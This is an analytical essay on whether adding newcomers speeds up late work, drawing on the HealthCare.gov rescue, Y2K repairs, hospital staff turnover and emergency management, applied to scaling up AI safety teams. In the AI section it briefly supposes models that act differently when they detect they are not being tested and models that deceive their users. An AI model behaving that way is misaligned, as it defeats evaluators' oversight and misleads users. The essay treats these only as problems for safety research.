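Engineers chose faults from a ranked list in the morning and reported back in the evening. A phone line between the sites stayed open day and night.

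If 40 people attended both of these meetings, they used 60 hours of working time a day. But before the launch, developers had changed parts of the system without checking the effect on other parts, which created faults that took weeks to trace. The meetings were worth the time if they prevented even a few such faults.

As Brooks would have expected, extra people couldn't speed up every fix. According to Brill, Zients asked every day whether the team would meet the deadline, and Dickerson kept answering that the team was working as fast as it could and would do so under any deadline.

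### Who made the repairs

Brill gives most of the credit to the outsiders, who he says rescued the site in about a tenth of the time the contractors had spent building it. But he also describes the outsiders leading dozens of the contractors' engineers. FierceHealthcare's *Management improvements fixed* also notes that many engineers on the rescue team had helped to create the faulty site. Smith later told The Huffington Post that the outside team's role was less to write code than to organise a site that wasn't ready for heavy traffic.

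Nobody seems to have published a count of repairs by employer. The government's progress report lists more than 400 fixes and improvements by the end of November, and a handful of outsiders who spent much of their time diagnosing and organising can't have made most of them. People who already knew the system did, and the newcomers made them more productive, whereas Brooks expected newcomers to make experienced staff less productive.

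HHS OIG, which interviewed mainly officials, staff and contractors, spreads the credit more widely. It says that CMS and its contractors changed strategy immediately after the launch and had a strong sense of urgency. Brill, who relied heavily on the rescuers and the White House, wrote that any improvements before mid-October came by chance, and Abbott told him there was "a total lack of urgency". Each account is more favourable to the people its author talked to most. But even HHS OIG found that the early repairs were poorly coordinated, and they produced no clear improvement before the outsiders came.

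### How much the site improved

CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013), published on 1 December, compares the site's performance before and after the repairs.

| Measure | Before | End of November |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 8 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Pages that failed | About 6% | About 0.75% |
| Share of the week the site was available | 42.9% | 95.1% |
| Users the site could handle at once | Not given | 50,000 |

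An application runs over many pages, so the fall in errors had a large effect on the chance of finishing one without an error. If an application takes 30 pages and failures are independent, cutting the failure rate per page from 6% to 0.75% raises that chance from 16% to 80%.

The availability figures exaggerate the improvement. CMS seems to label each week by its last day, so the 42.9% covers 27 October to 2 November. The site was down for about 96 hours that week. Equipment failures at a data centre caused two outages totalling 77 hours according to Brill, or 60 according to HHS OIG, so most of the downtime had little to do with the software. The following week, when the site was available 71.9% of the time, may be a fairer starting point. However, Nextgov's *The Biggest News in the Healthcare.gov Report* (2013) noted that Zients had said availability was similar to the lowest figure throughout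 October. There was so little monitoring then that he could only have been estimating.

The site's capacity is also in some doubt. Before the repairs, officials gave figures of 50,000 and 100,000 simultaneous users, while a member of the rescue team told Brill that the real number was "maybe a few thousand". For December, HHS OIG says only that the site could handle more than 35,000. Brill reports a peak of 83,000 on 23 December, while HHS OIG gives 49,156 for 24 December, the last day to sign up for January cover.

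The standard for "working" was also modest. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *HealthCare.gov Headaches Continue* (2013) objected that the administration had defined the "vast majority" of users as 80%. The committee opposed the law, but its objection was fair, because that definition left out one user in five. Parts of the system that users didn't see were still missing. In February 2014, the site could not resolve about 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases where an applicant's details didn't match government records.

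Even so, the enrolment figures leave little doubt that the site had recovered. Only 26,794 people enrolled through it in October, but 129,000 did so on 23 December alone. By the end of the first enrolment period in spring 2014, HHS OIG counted 5.4 million people who had chosen a plan through the federal marketplace. The US Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* gives 5.3 million, out of 8 million enrolments nationwide. It gives a national total of 11.7 million for the next period, which ended in February 2015.

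### Hardware, scope, dates and hours

It is hard to say how much the newcomers contributed, because during those weeks the government also used the other three options open to the manager of a late project.

The government postponed the website for small businesses by a year, delayed the Spanish-language site until December, and gave people nine more days to sign up for insurance starting in January. The people repairing the site worked extremely long hours. Some CMS staff and contractors reported 24-hour shifts, and some of the people brought in from outside slept five to ten hours in total over three or four days. The intense work continued well beyond a few weeks, until Christmas. In 2014, staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they were struggling to stay focused and energetic, and some key people left CMS or moved to other work there to escape the strain.

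The engineers also added 12 servers to the main database, tripling the amount it could process, and doubled the capacity of the website itself. Before that, a shortage of computing capacity had limited their ability to make changes. HHS OIG says progress accelerated once the shortage eased in mid-November.

The record of repairs fits that timing. CMS's chart shows roughly 100 fixes by 2 November, almost none in the following week, and about 350 more by the end of the month. So the newcomers had been there three weeks before repairs sped up. The engineers may have needed that long to find the faults and get used to the new way of working, or they may mainly have been waiting for hardware. If hardware was the main delay, this case also supports the view that computing power can be scarcer than people.

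### Less to learn for diagnosis than for building

A later change of contractor shows how much longer newcomers can need to take over a system's development. In January 2014, CMS brought in Accenture to replace CGI. Although Accenture had worked on several state insurance marketplaces and had already built one of the federal system's links to the tax authority, its staff began by shadowing CGI's. They supported CGI until the end of February, led the work in March with CGI's support, and took over fully only after the enrolment period closed at the end of that month.

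The handover took about three months, whereas the first monitoring took one day and the cache took four. The comparison isn't exact, because CMS planned the handover around an enrolment period and had good reason to be cautious. Accenture's staff might have managed it sooner in an emergency. But they had to understand the code well enough to be responsible for it, whereas the outsiders could leave that to CGI's engineers while they measured the site, asked questions and decided what to fix first.

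One of the outsiders' repairs also suggests that building takes more local knowledge. On 6 November, the component that gave each applicant a unique identifier became so overloaded that the site was effectively down. Smith recognised the problem from almost all his earlier work and wrote a patch with the site's developers. A few days later, the team found that the new identifiers had the wrong number of digits for the insurance companies and had to remove the patch. On 20 November, the old component brought the site down again, and a corrected patch solved the problem. Smith's general experience quickly led him to a solution, but neither he nor the developers had accounted for a detail specific to this system.

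Newcomers who diagnose problems and make decisions may therefore need much less time to learn the system than newcomers who build. They may also take up less of the experts' time, since a few of them can ask questions on behalf of everyone. But the faults they found at HealthCare.gov were basic. Such newcomers would find far fewer faults if the team already monitored its system, cached its data and had a clear leader.

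The outsiders also needed cooperation and authority. Abbott said that if the existing staff had refused outside help, it would have been simpler to write a new site than to understand the old one. CGI's engineers were exhausted and under public attack, so the group had to convince them that it hadn't come to assign blame. Without the White House's support, the seven outsiders could hardly have persuaded CMS to bypass its release process on their first evening.

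### Rescues that fail

People study the HealthCare.gov rescue because it worked. A failed rescue by equally good engineers would attract fewer books and magazine articles. The case therefore shows that a few newcomers can help a late project, but not how often they do.

The best available comparison is between attempts on the same site. Before the launch, CMS added many people and made its chief operating officer head of the project, but it set no clear agenda and didn't tell the full team about the appointment, and the site failed. In October, a much smaller group arrived with monitoring, a single control room and the power to make decisions, and the site recovered. In 2014, CMS again added technical staff in the last weeks before an enrolment period, but it had cut about half of the planned additions to the site seven months before the opening, which went much better. An official told HHS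 OIG that "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge."

The attempts differ in other ways, though. The August staff joined an unfinished system that nobody had tested as a whole, while the October group could watch real users run into its faults.

Dickerson has since made a business of such rescues. In *Mikey Dickerson and Crisis Engineering*, a Google podcast interview from April 2026, he said that about two-thirds of his firm's consulting is listening, often to staff who have been describing the same problem for years. He prefers to arrive when an organisation is desperate, because executives are otherwise reluctant to let outsiders question the people who do the routine work. Even then, he wouldn't call every outcome a success. He gave no success rate for his own clients, but said that organisations in a crisis most often muddle through, with a few half-finished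 changes.

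## The year-2000 repair effort

The group that rescued HealthCare.gov was small and had six weeks. In the late 1990s, governments and companies put far more people to work repairing old programs that would misread dates from 1 January 2000 onwards, a fault widely known as the Y2K bug. Most of these organizations finished in time. Few urgent projects have had such good conditions for adding people, because everyone knew the deadline years ahead and the fault was easy to describe.

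### Two-digit years

From the 1950s until the early 1990s, programmers commonly stored a year as two digits, at first because computer memory was expensive. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 in 1999 and get 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Other programs would sort records from 2000 before records from 1999.

Managers could not move the date. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, written for the US Department of Commerce, Brown and Campbell (1999) explained that some software would fail even before the new year because it looked ahead to the next month or quarter. Managers could still cut the scope by repairing the important systems first.

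### From inventory to contingency plans

The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) audits the government for Congress. Its *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) set out the work for federal agencies.

Agencies began by listing their systems, the data those systems exchanged and the people responsible for them. Many systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), John Koskinen, chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said no federal agency had had a complete inventory before. Agencies then ranked the systems by how much harm a failure would do. Programmers can't judge this alone, so GAO wanted the offices that used the systems to take part.

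Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. They could expand each year to four digits, a lasting fix that required changing the stored data and every program that read it. Or they could keep two digits and reinterpret them around a "pivot year". With a pivot of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This avoids converting the data, but two systems with different pivots can interpret the same two digits differently. For example, a system with a pivot of 30 reads "35" as 1935, while one with a pivot of 40 reads it as 2035.

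Testing came next. In IBM's approach, staff tested each program alone, then related programs together, then the whole system, and finally the system with live data. Agencies also wrote contingency plans, such as processing payments by hand, in case a repair failed or another organisation sent bad data.

The table gives a rough judgement, based on GAO's account of these steps, of how far newcomers could share each one.

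| Step | Partitionable part | Part that needed people who knew the system |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Listing equipment and programs, office by office | Working out which systems depend on each other |
| Ranking | Very little | Judging what would stop if a system failed |
| Repair | Finding and changing dates, program by program | Handling programs with missing documentation |
| Testing | Testing single programs | Judging whether linked systems give the right results |
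| Contingency plans | Staffing standby teams | Designing procedures that work without the system |

Managers could divide the repairs into small tasks. Brown and Campbell report, for example, that the railway company Union Pacific had 7,000 programs containing 12 million lines of code and estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year. That averages about 29 hours per program, so a newcomer could learn the method on a few programs and then repeat it on dozens more.

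Testing was harder to divide and took a large share of the effort. GAO expected it to take more than a year and possibly over half of an agency's year-2000 budget and resources. Brown and Campbell reported estimates of up to half of the total cost and noted that the repairs were fairly cheap. These figures are close to Brooks's rule that testing takes half of a software schedule.

Suppose 100 people need six months to repair their programs and six more to test them. Doubling the staff cuts the repairs to three months, but if the tests must run in a fixed order and still take six months, the whole job only drops from 12 months to nine. GAO wanted agencies to finish repairs by mid-1998, which would have left 18 months for the remaining work before 2000.

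The programs weren't completely separate. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* pointed out that an unrepaired system could send bad dates to a repaired one. Teams therefore had to agree on date formats or build filters between systems.

### Where the people came from

DeBare (1998) reported in *Programmers in the Driver's Seat* that experts expected the United States to need 300,000 to 500,000 programmers for year-2000 repairs, equivalent to a quarter of its software workforce. There seems to be no reliable count of how many took part, but the prediction looks high for full-time staff. Brown and Campbell put US spending at about $30 billion a year at its peak. At $60 an hour, that would have paid for 250,000 full-time programmers if none of it had gone to equipment.

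Employers turned to beginners and retirees. Keane, a Boston consulting firm, trained 500 beginners in 1996, many of them liberal arts graduates. Other firms brought back retired programmers who knew COBOL, an old business language that few younger people had learned. DeBare interviewed one who was 72. From March 1998, federal agencies could rehire retirees for this work without the usual cut in their pay or military pension. A retiree who returned to her old agency might already know its systems and so be much less of a newcomer than a younger programmer with better general skills.

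Much of the work that American companies sent abroad went to India, where pay was typically a quarter of the US level. Tata Consultancy opened a site in Madras designed for about 2,000 programmers. The company's US staff could define a job during the day and send it to India overnight. Herbsleb and Mockus found that software changes involving several sites usually take much longer than changes made at one site, so this arrangement depended on jobs that needed little discussion.

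### Wages and shortages

DeBare reported that pay for year-2000 programmers rose from about $40 an hour to about $60, though some observers had predicted $100 or more. Prudential Securities promised $30,000 to staff who stayed through January 2000. One bank lost a project manager of 21 years to a firm that offered two and a half times her salary. When a whole industry hires at once, one team's new recruit may be the expert another team most needs.

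In a report on staffing, also titled *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, GAO (1998) found that 13 of 24 large federal agencies were worried about finding or keeping enough people. The Farm Service Agency had lost 28 of its 403 computing staff in six months. But GAO called the evidence largely anecdotal. Agencies blamed staffing for delays to only six of the government's more than 7,000 critical systems.

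The Office of Management and Budget, which oversaw the agencies' work, later told GAO that tools that partly automated the repairs had removed the concern about a shortage of technicians. The rise in pay suggests that programmers were scarce for a time, but the shortage doesn't seem to have stopped much critical work.

Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Most of those in the table come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

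| Spending | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US federal government, total | $8.34 billion |
| Emergency funds that Congress approved in October 1998 | $3.35 billion |
| US government and businesses, Commerce Department | About $100 billion |
| US total, Gartner Group | $150 to $225 billion |
| World total, International Data Corporation | $320 billion |
| World total, a Newsweek journalist | $500 billion |

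### A late start and a fast finish

The federal effort fell behind GAO's timetable. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest agencies had finished assessing their systems, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. In May 1997, 21% of critical systems were ready. A year later the share was only about 40%, according to *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, GAO's June 1998 testimony to Congress. By December 1999 the share had reached 99.9%.

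The share rose by about 1.6 percentage points a month in the first of those years and 3.2 points a month afterwards, while agencies were receiving more money and attention. This is evidence that Brooks's law doesn't apply to all late work. Agencies that were behind schedule with 18 months left added resources and finished.

It is unclear how much the extra people contributed. A system counted as ready only after testing, so many would have become ready late in the effort even if staffing had stayed constant. The agencies also reported the figures themselves. Some agencies improved their management as well as their staffing. In January 1998, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration had no central programme for the work, an incomplete inventory and no schedule. It then set up a strong programme office, and GAO judged its progress excellent by September 1999.

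### Why so many people could help

Long notice made training worthwhile. Keane's 1996 recruits had more than three years before the deadline, so even one who needed a year to reach full speed could work at that pace for two. The Australian Treasury noted that firms could plan for the problem because, unlike most economic disturbances, its date was known precisely (reported in The Canberra Times, *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*).

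The repetition in year-2000 repairs mattered at least as much. Newcomers to most software projects have to learn what the system does before they can change it safely, but someone who knew the language and the fault could repair many programs without learning much about the business behind each one. People working on different systems could also share tools and solutions. The Food and Drug Administration's website on whether medical devices would work correctly received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999.

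Staff could also check whether they had finished by setting the clock on a separate test system past the end of 1999, running the program and comparing the results with what they expected. Brown and Campbell cited experts who found that 5 to 10% of repaired and extensively tested software still had some defect. But the tests let managers accept a newcomer's work without relying entirely on an expert's opinion.

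Finally, organisations stopped making other changes. GAO advised agencies to defer or cancel new systems where necessary and move the resources to repairs. Doing so made more experts available. In late 1999, some companies stopped installing new software and equipment so that they wouldn't disturb systems they had already tested and have to test them again.

### Necessary or excessive?

Very little went seriously wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. The Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. His blog post *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005) contrasted Australia, which he said had spent $12 billion, with countries that did almost nothing and were unaffected.

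That comparison seriously weakens the claim that the repairs prevented a disaster everywhere. GAO (1998) told Congress that an informal World Bank survey of 127 countries in June 1998 had identified only 18 with a national programme, though there were no conclusive data for 65 of the others. The Senate committee admitted that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

The committee offered several explanations. The United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, and its systems were more interconnected than most. Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and multinational companies repaired their own operations abroad. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back or switched to manual work. Others may have hidden their problems. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about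 theirs (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

Quiggin's case is strongest for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and traffic lights. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Fixing systems only after they failed was probably also the right policy for many small businesses. Quiggin's later retrospective, *Y2K*, says that even an American report that called the repair programme a success reached this conclusion.

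The software fault was real, though often easy to correct afterwards. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most came from healthcare providers that hadn't upgraded their systems, and the contractors sent the claims back. A more serious failure interrupted a military satellite intelligence system until 3 January.

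Repairing critical systems was probably sensible, but much of the other work could have waited. The evidence is thin, since Quiggin notes that almost no serious peer-reviewed research examined the costs and benefits. But the dispute is mainly about whether the work was worth doing, and large numbers of people did complete it, even if some of it was unnecessary.

The late starters' success is harder to interpret. They may have repaired their systems in a few months, which would show that shared tools can make a late surge very productive, or they may have had little to repair, in which case their success is not evidence about surges.

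### How an AI crunch period would differ

Some AI safety work resembles the year-2000 repairs. Newcomers could read transcripts for a known kind of misbehaviour or run established evaluations on many versions of a model. OpenAI's job-by-job review after the Hugging Face incident was much like the way the agencies worked through their old systems. A company could also freeze other changes, as OpenAI partly did when it paused training. But AI agents may take over much of the repetitive work, leaving newcomers fewer of the tasks they can learn fastest.

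A crunch period would probably come with far less notice than the year 2000 did. Cotra spoke of a period of six to eighteen months, and nobody knows when it will begin. A company that waited for clear signs before training people couldn't start more than three years ahead, as Keane did. The skills would also be harder to find outside the company, because hardly anyone outside an AI company knows its internal tools, whereas thousands of retired programmers knew COBOL.

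Safety researchers would also face a much less well-defined fault than year-2000 programmers did. The programmers knew what was wrong before they opened a program, and a test with the clock set forward would usually show whether they had fixed it. Safety researchers may not know which dangerous tendencies a new model has, and a model that passes their tests may behave differently if it detects that it is not being tested. The model may also change while they are studying it, whereas the old programs mostly stayed the same.

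A large surge of people would help most if researchers had already found a specific fault and written a reliable test for it. If a known error had affected thousands of evaluation scripts, for example, newcomers could repair them one at a time. They would be much less useful for finding out why a model had started to deceive its users.

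## Newly arrived staff in hospitals and emergencies

The effect of newcomers is easier to measure in hospitals than in projects like HealthCare.gov or the year-2000 repairs, where nobody knows how the work would have gone without them. Hospitals record how long patients stay and how many die, and in many countries new doctors start on the same date every year, regardless of how well the hospital is doing.

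### The July turnover

Residents, who are medical school graduates training on the job for three to five years, provide much of the care in US teaching hospitals. At the start of July the most senior residents leave, new graduates arrive, and the rest move up a level. A new resident may have the same duties on her first day as someone with a year's experience had in June. The attending physicians, fully qualified doctors who supervise the residents, don't change over in July, and neither do the nurses.

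Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, measured the effect with records from about 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001. They took the change from April–May to July–August in teaching hospitals and subtracted the change over the same months in hospitals without residents, because more patients die in winter and a simple comparison between months would be misleading. They also adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses. "Major" teaching hospitals had at least one resident for every four beds, and "minor" ones had fewer.

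| Change after the July turnover | Minor teaching hospitals | Major teaching hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 0.05 days longer (0.9%) | 0.11 days longer (1.9%) |
| Death rate | No significant change | 0.12 percentage points higher (4.3%) |

In major hospitals, both effects lasted about six months. Huckman and Barro estimated that the turnover brought forward 1,500 to 2,750 deaths a year nationwide. They found no sign that healthier patients avoided teaching hospitals in July, which would have left those hospitals with sicker patients on average.

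Among major hospitals, deaths rose least in those that relied most on residents, where the largest rise might be expected. Huckman and Barro split these hospitals into thirds by residents per bed and found that the death rate rose by 0.17 and 0.15 points in the lower two thirds, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the top third. Supervision may explain this. The death rate hardly rose in the fifth of major hospitals with the most attending physicians per resident, compared with a rise of 0.15 points in the others. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the ratio doesn't measure how closely the physicians supervised. Stays lengthened by similar amounts whatever the ratio. If the pattern is real, supervisors can catch newcomers' dangerous mistakes but can't make newcomers work as fast as the people they replaced.

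In a revised version of their paper, written with Hummy Song, Huckman and Barro found that performance at major teaching hospitals began to decline gradually several months before July, as Roberto reported in *Employee Turnover* (2014). They suggested that this was because hospitals start moving responsibilities to different people before the changeover. If so, part of the decline comes from handing work over, which a team that keeps its experts might largely avoid.

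### Slower care, but perhaps no more deaths

*July Effect*, a 2011 review of 39 studies by Young, Ranji and colleagues, concluded that mortality rises at the changeover. Only six of the 27 studies that measured deaths had found an increase, but five of those six were among the 11 with better designs. Another review of this research reached a different conclusion about deaths.

In *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies published up to December 2019, and 92 of them found no effect of any kind. Pooling the 49 studies with usable data on deaths gave an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.05. The result for serious complications was almost the same. Zogg and colleagues also examined nearly six million hospital stays and found no effect on readmissions for any of seven conditions.

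The reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huckman and Barro's 4.3% increase corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.04, which is within Zogg and colleagues' interval. The pooled result makes a large average effect unlikely but doesn't rule out one as small as Huckman and Barro's. Seasonal differences in deaths may also have masked an effect in some of the pooled studies. Studies that compared the start of the training year with the rest found slightly fewer deaths at the start, as we would expect when the rest includes winter. Studies that compared the start with only the last quarter gave an odds ratio of 1.03, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.11.

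Studies of particular illnesses mostly find no increase in deaths. AONL's *Study debunks 'July effect'* describes a review of 470,000 heart procedures that found no difference in deaths, complications, costs or length of stay. The researchers noted that heart surgeons work in teams and supervise new residents strictly. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* found no significant difference for bleeding in the upper gut, but its confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.40 does not rule out a serious effect.

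The most alarming result concerns the highest-risk heart-attack patients at hospitals that relied heavily on residents. Mark's *The July Effect That Wasn't* reports that a 2013 paper by Jena and colleagues found that 18.8% of these patients died in May and 22.7% in July. Mark, who thinks the July effect is a myth, objects that the difference is no longer significant if June replaces May, but June is a poor baseline because some hospitals start the changeover that month. His stronger objection is that a 2023 study of 1.3 million heart-attack admissions found lower mortality in July than in May.

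The evidence that care slows down is more consistent. Four of the seven better-designed studies of efficiency that Young and colleagues reviewed found a decline, and those that found longer stays reported increases of 0.3% to 7.2%. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* (Celdir, Wehby and colleagues, 2025) compared about 102,000 hospital stays in May and July. It found no effect on deaths among people with this liver disease, but stays in teaching hospitals were 3% longer than the trend in other hospitals would predict. The reported figure for patients with severe complications was 19%. That looks too high, because the separate results, a 1% rise in teaching hospitals and a 7% fall in the others, imply only about 9%. Stays in teaching hospitals hardly changed for either group of patients, so the whole effect depends on the assumption that they would otherwise have shortened as they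 did elsewhere.

Mark suggests that new residents are slow because they are careful. If so, hospitals accept slower work to keep patients safe. A safety team could do the same by checking everything a newcomer does, but if the deadline is fixed, the lost time will leave some work unfinished.

### Experienced people in an unfamiliar place

New residents are both inexperienced and new to the hospital. A study by Haller and colleagues, reviewed by Young and colleagues, separates the two factors. In procedures by trainee anaesthetists, undesirable events were as common among fifth-year trainees who had just arrived at the hospital as among first-years. Four years of general experience evidently didn't make up for not knowing the hospital. This is the best hospital evidence for treating even a senior recruit as a newcomer.

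In a larger study, *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014) examined nurses in the US hospital system for military veterans. They linked patients' records to the staff records of the units that treated them, so they could separate a nurse's education from her time on that unit. The sample covered 907,993 patients in 151 units at 76 hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do experienced, established nurse teams impact patient length-of-stay?* Each extra year that nurses had spent on their unit was associated with 1.33% shorter stays, or about an hour and a half less on a five-day stay.

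Patients also stayed longer when an experienced nurse was absent or a new one joined, and the change in the team's average skill and experience could not fully explain the increase. Temporary agency nurses also made the team less productive. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that an hour of overtime from a unit's own nurses shortened stays more than an hour from an agency nurse did. This supports having existing staff work longer hours rather than bringing in newcomers, at least where the staff aren't already exhausted. But units may call in agency nurses when the unit is already in difficulty, which would make those nurses look less effective than they are.

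A new nurse who disrupts the team for some weeks may still be worth hiring. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartel, Phibbs and colleagues (2011) found that higher staffing improved patients' outcomes.

Kelly, Propper and Zaranko, in *Team Composition and the Returns to Human Capital*, found less benefit from knowing a particular team than Bartel and colleagues did. More patients died when a hospital was short of nurses with general skills and experience of that hospital, but experience of the particular ward or team made no clear difference. The two results could both be right, because Bartel and colleagues measured length of stay rather than deaths. Someone who knows the hospital but not the ward may work more slowly without putting patients at greater risk. This is mildly encouraging for an AI company that moves engineers to a safety team from elsewhere in the company.

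### The return of former staff in 2020

In March 2020 England's National Health Service (NHS) asked former staff to return to help with Covid-19. The regulator for nurses and midwives opened a temporary register for people who had left the profession in the previous five years. NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020) tracked their move from the register to the wards.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
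|---|---|---|
| Eligible, across the UK | 73,000 | |
| Joined the temporary register | 14,251 | 20% |
| Had an address in England | 11,834 | 83% |
| Cleared, with details sent to employers | 3,490 | 29% |
| Employed through the scheme | 1,007 | 29% |

About one in 12 of the English volunteers got a job this way. The true number who returned was higher, because some people contacted hospitals directly and nobody counted them.

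The figures for all health professions are similar. By July 2020, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament, 15,245 former staff had passed their checks, 8,755 had been "deployed to acute services for employment" and 2,140 had been employed. "Deployed" probably means only that employers had received their details, as it does in the nursing review. The number of volunteers is less certain. Healthcare Digital's *Over 2,000 staff have returned to NHS to fight COVID-19* cites unnamed reports of 25,000. More than 4,000 people were eventually employed through the scheme, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*, but that includes people who gave vaccinations.

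Many of the nurses were held up by a central process. After joining the register they filled in a survey, and a contractor, Capita, then took an average of 26.5 days to send their details to an employer. The survey collected too little information about their skills and the shifts they could work, so local staff had to screen them again. Nobody picked out the returners with intensive-care experience when hospitals needed them most. Some people's circumstances changed while they waited. National officials thought hospitals had also needed fewer people than expected, but hospital nursing directors disputed this and said they would have hired more returners if they had known more about them.

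Returners who already had a link to a hospital got many more shifts than those who didn't. NHS Professionals, which supplies temporary staff, had 7,153 people ready to work whom a hospital had already approved, typically because they used to work there. It booked 134,458 shifts for them, about 19 each. Another 3,001 people were ready to work but had no existing link to a hospital, and they got about six shifts each. The first group included healthcare assistants as well as nurses, so the comparison isn't exact, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

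Supervision was a problem for the returners who did reach a ward. Some had a day or half a day of training and others had none. Their colleagues often didn't know they were returners and expected them to look after a normal number of patients. Some returners felt overwhelmed and left.

In a small survey, 11 nursing directors said they had moved up to a quarter of their staff to Covid wards from elsewhere in the same hospital, and that these moves provided over 75% of the increase in nurses on those wards. The nurses could start without new employment checks, though working outside their usual field strained them and their supervisors. The moves were possible because hospitals had stopped most non-urgent care, much as organisations froze other changes during the year-2000 repairs.

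### One supervisor for five people

For emergency response, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recommends one supervisor for every five people, with a normal range of three to seven. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* calls the ratio "only a guideline" and notes that incidents often need a different ratio. Another US government training text, *Command and Management Under NIMS*, allows exceptions where the risk is low or people work close together.

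The rule belongs to the Incident Command System, a standard way to organise a response involving several agencies. EMSI's *The History of the Incident Command System* traces it to FIRESCOPE, a group of agencies in southern California that wanted a better way to manage wildfires. Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System* explains that during major fires in the 1970s there was no clear leader and no basic structure for who reported to whom.

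There is little evidence for the figure of five people per supervisor. A training manual, *Introduction to the Incident Command System*, justifies it with a "basic management axiom" and with experience. Decades of use in real emergencies are some evidence for the rule, since one that regularly failed would probably not have lasted. But they are weak evidence for exactly five, because agencies could also have used the system successfully with four or eight people per supervisor.

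The number of people each supervisor directs matters because supervisors need supervisors too. A hundred responders need 53 people above them if each supervisor directs three, 25 if each directs five, and 19 if each directs seven. New arrivals who need close attention therefore require far more leaders than the same number who can mostly work alone.

The rule is also probably too generous for a research team, because a senior researcher has her own work to do, whereas an incident supervisor's main job is to direct other people. If reviewing one newcomer's work takes four hours a week, as estimated earlier, reviewing the work of five would take half of her 40-hour week, not counting the time she spends teaching them.

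### Why clinicians are easier to place than researchers

A hospital can judge roughly what a nurse can do from her licence, and many of her tasks follow standard procedures that vary little between hospitals, so a returning nurse could be useful on her first shift. AI safety has no equivalent licence, and each company has its own tools, so a recruit to a safety team may spend her first week learning how to start an experiment. The NHS took nearly four weeks to process people even though they had a recognised qualification, so an AI company that had to check strangers without one might take longer.

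Hospitals also have more practice at absorbing newcomers. They take in new residents every July, and the ratio of supervisors to trainees stays about the same. In a surge, the number of newcomers rises but the number of experts doesn't, so each newcomer gets less supervision. The small or absent effect on deaths in July may therefore be too optimistic a guide to how well a safety team would work after suddenly doubling in size.

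The July studies, however, measure what happens when beginners replace experienced people. A safety team that adds newcomers keeps its experts and their knowledge, whereas a hospital loses the knowledge of the senior residents who leave. The team can also start newcomers on work where mistakes do little harm, while a ward has to give many of its new doctors patients straight away.

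## Whether preparation can raise the limit

Hospitals have supervisors and standard procedures in place before each year's new doctors arrive. An AI safety team could also prepare for newcomers before a crunch, while its experts still have some time to spare. Preparation can shorten ramp-up and reduce the expert time each newcomer needs. But it takes expert time now, and the surge it prepares for may never come.

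In the earlier example of Jones's break-even formula, training lasted 20 working days and took eight days of expert time, so the newcomer broke even after about 33 days. If preparation halved both figures, the break-even time would fall to about 17 days. The number of newcomers a team can support would rise by less, because preparation mostly reduces teaching, and someone would still have to review all the newcomers' work. If a newcomer needs three hours of answers and two hours of review each week, halving the questions cuts the total from 5 hours to 3.5, so the same expert time could support about 40% more newcomers.

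### Cohen and Levinthal's absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, companies that do their own research are better at using other people's. Prior knowledge also helps individuals learn. In one experiment Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP.

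For a team facing a surge, absorptive capacity is the number of people it can absorb, and the newcomers do most of the learning because they lack knowledge the team already has. Several of Cohen and Levinthal's points still apply. Brief exposure to a subject isn't enough, since people who stop practising one kind of problem too early carry little of what they learned over to the next. People also need to know who knows what. A firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to build the skill later, which is a reason to prepare before anyone knows when the crunch will start.

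### Documents, tools and permissions

Up-to-date documentation saves expert time because newcomers can look things up instead of asking. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), An Ju and three colleagues interviewed 15 managers at Microsoft and 32 developers who had recently joined their teams. The developers tended to search the documents before asking anyone. In a follow-up survey, 90% of developers agreed that complete, current and well-organised documentation helps newcomers learn. The survey measured opinion rather than time saved, but the result fits the earlier finding that poor documentation delayed many new hires at Microsoft.

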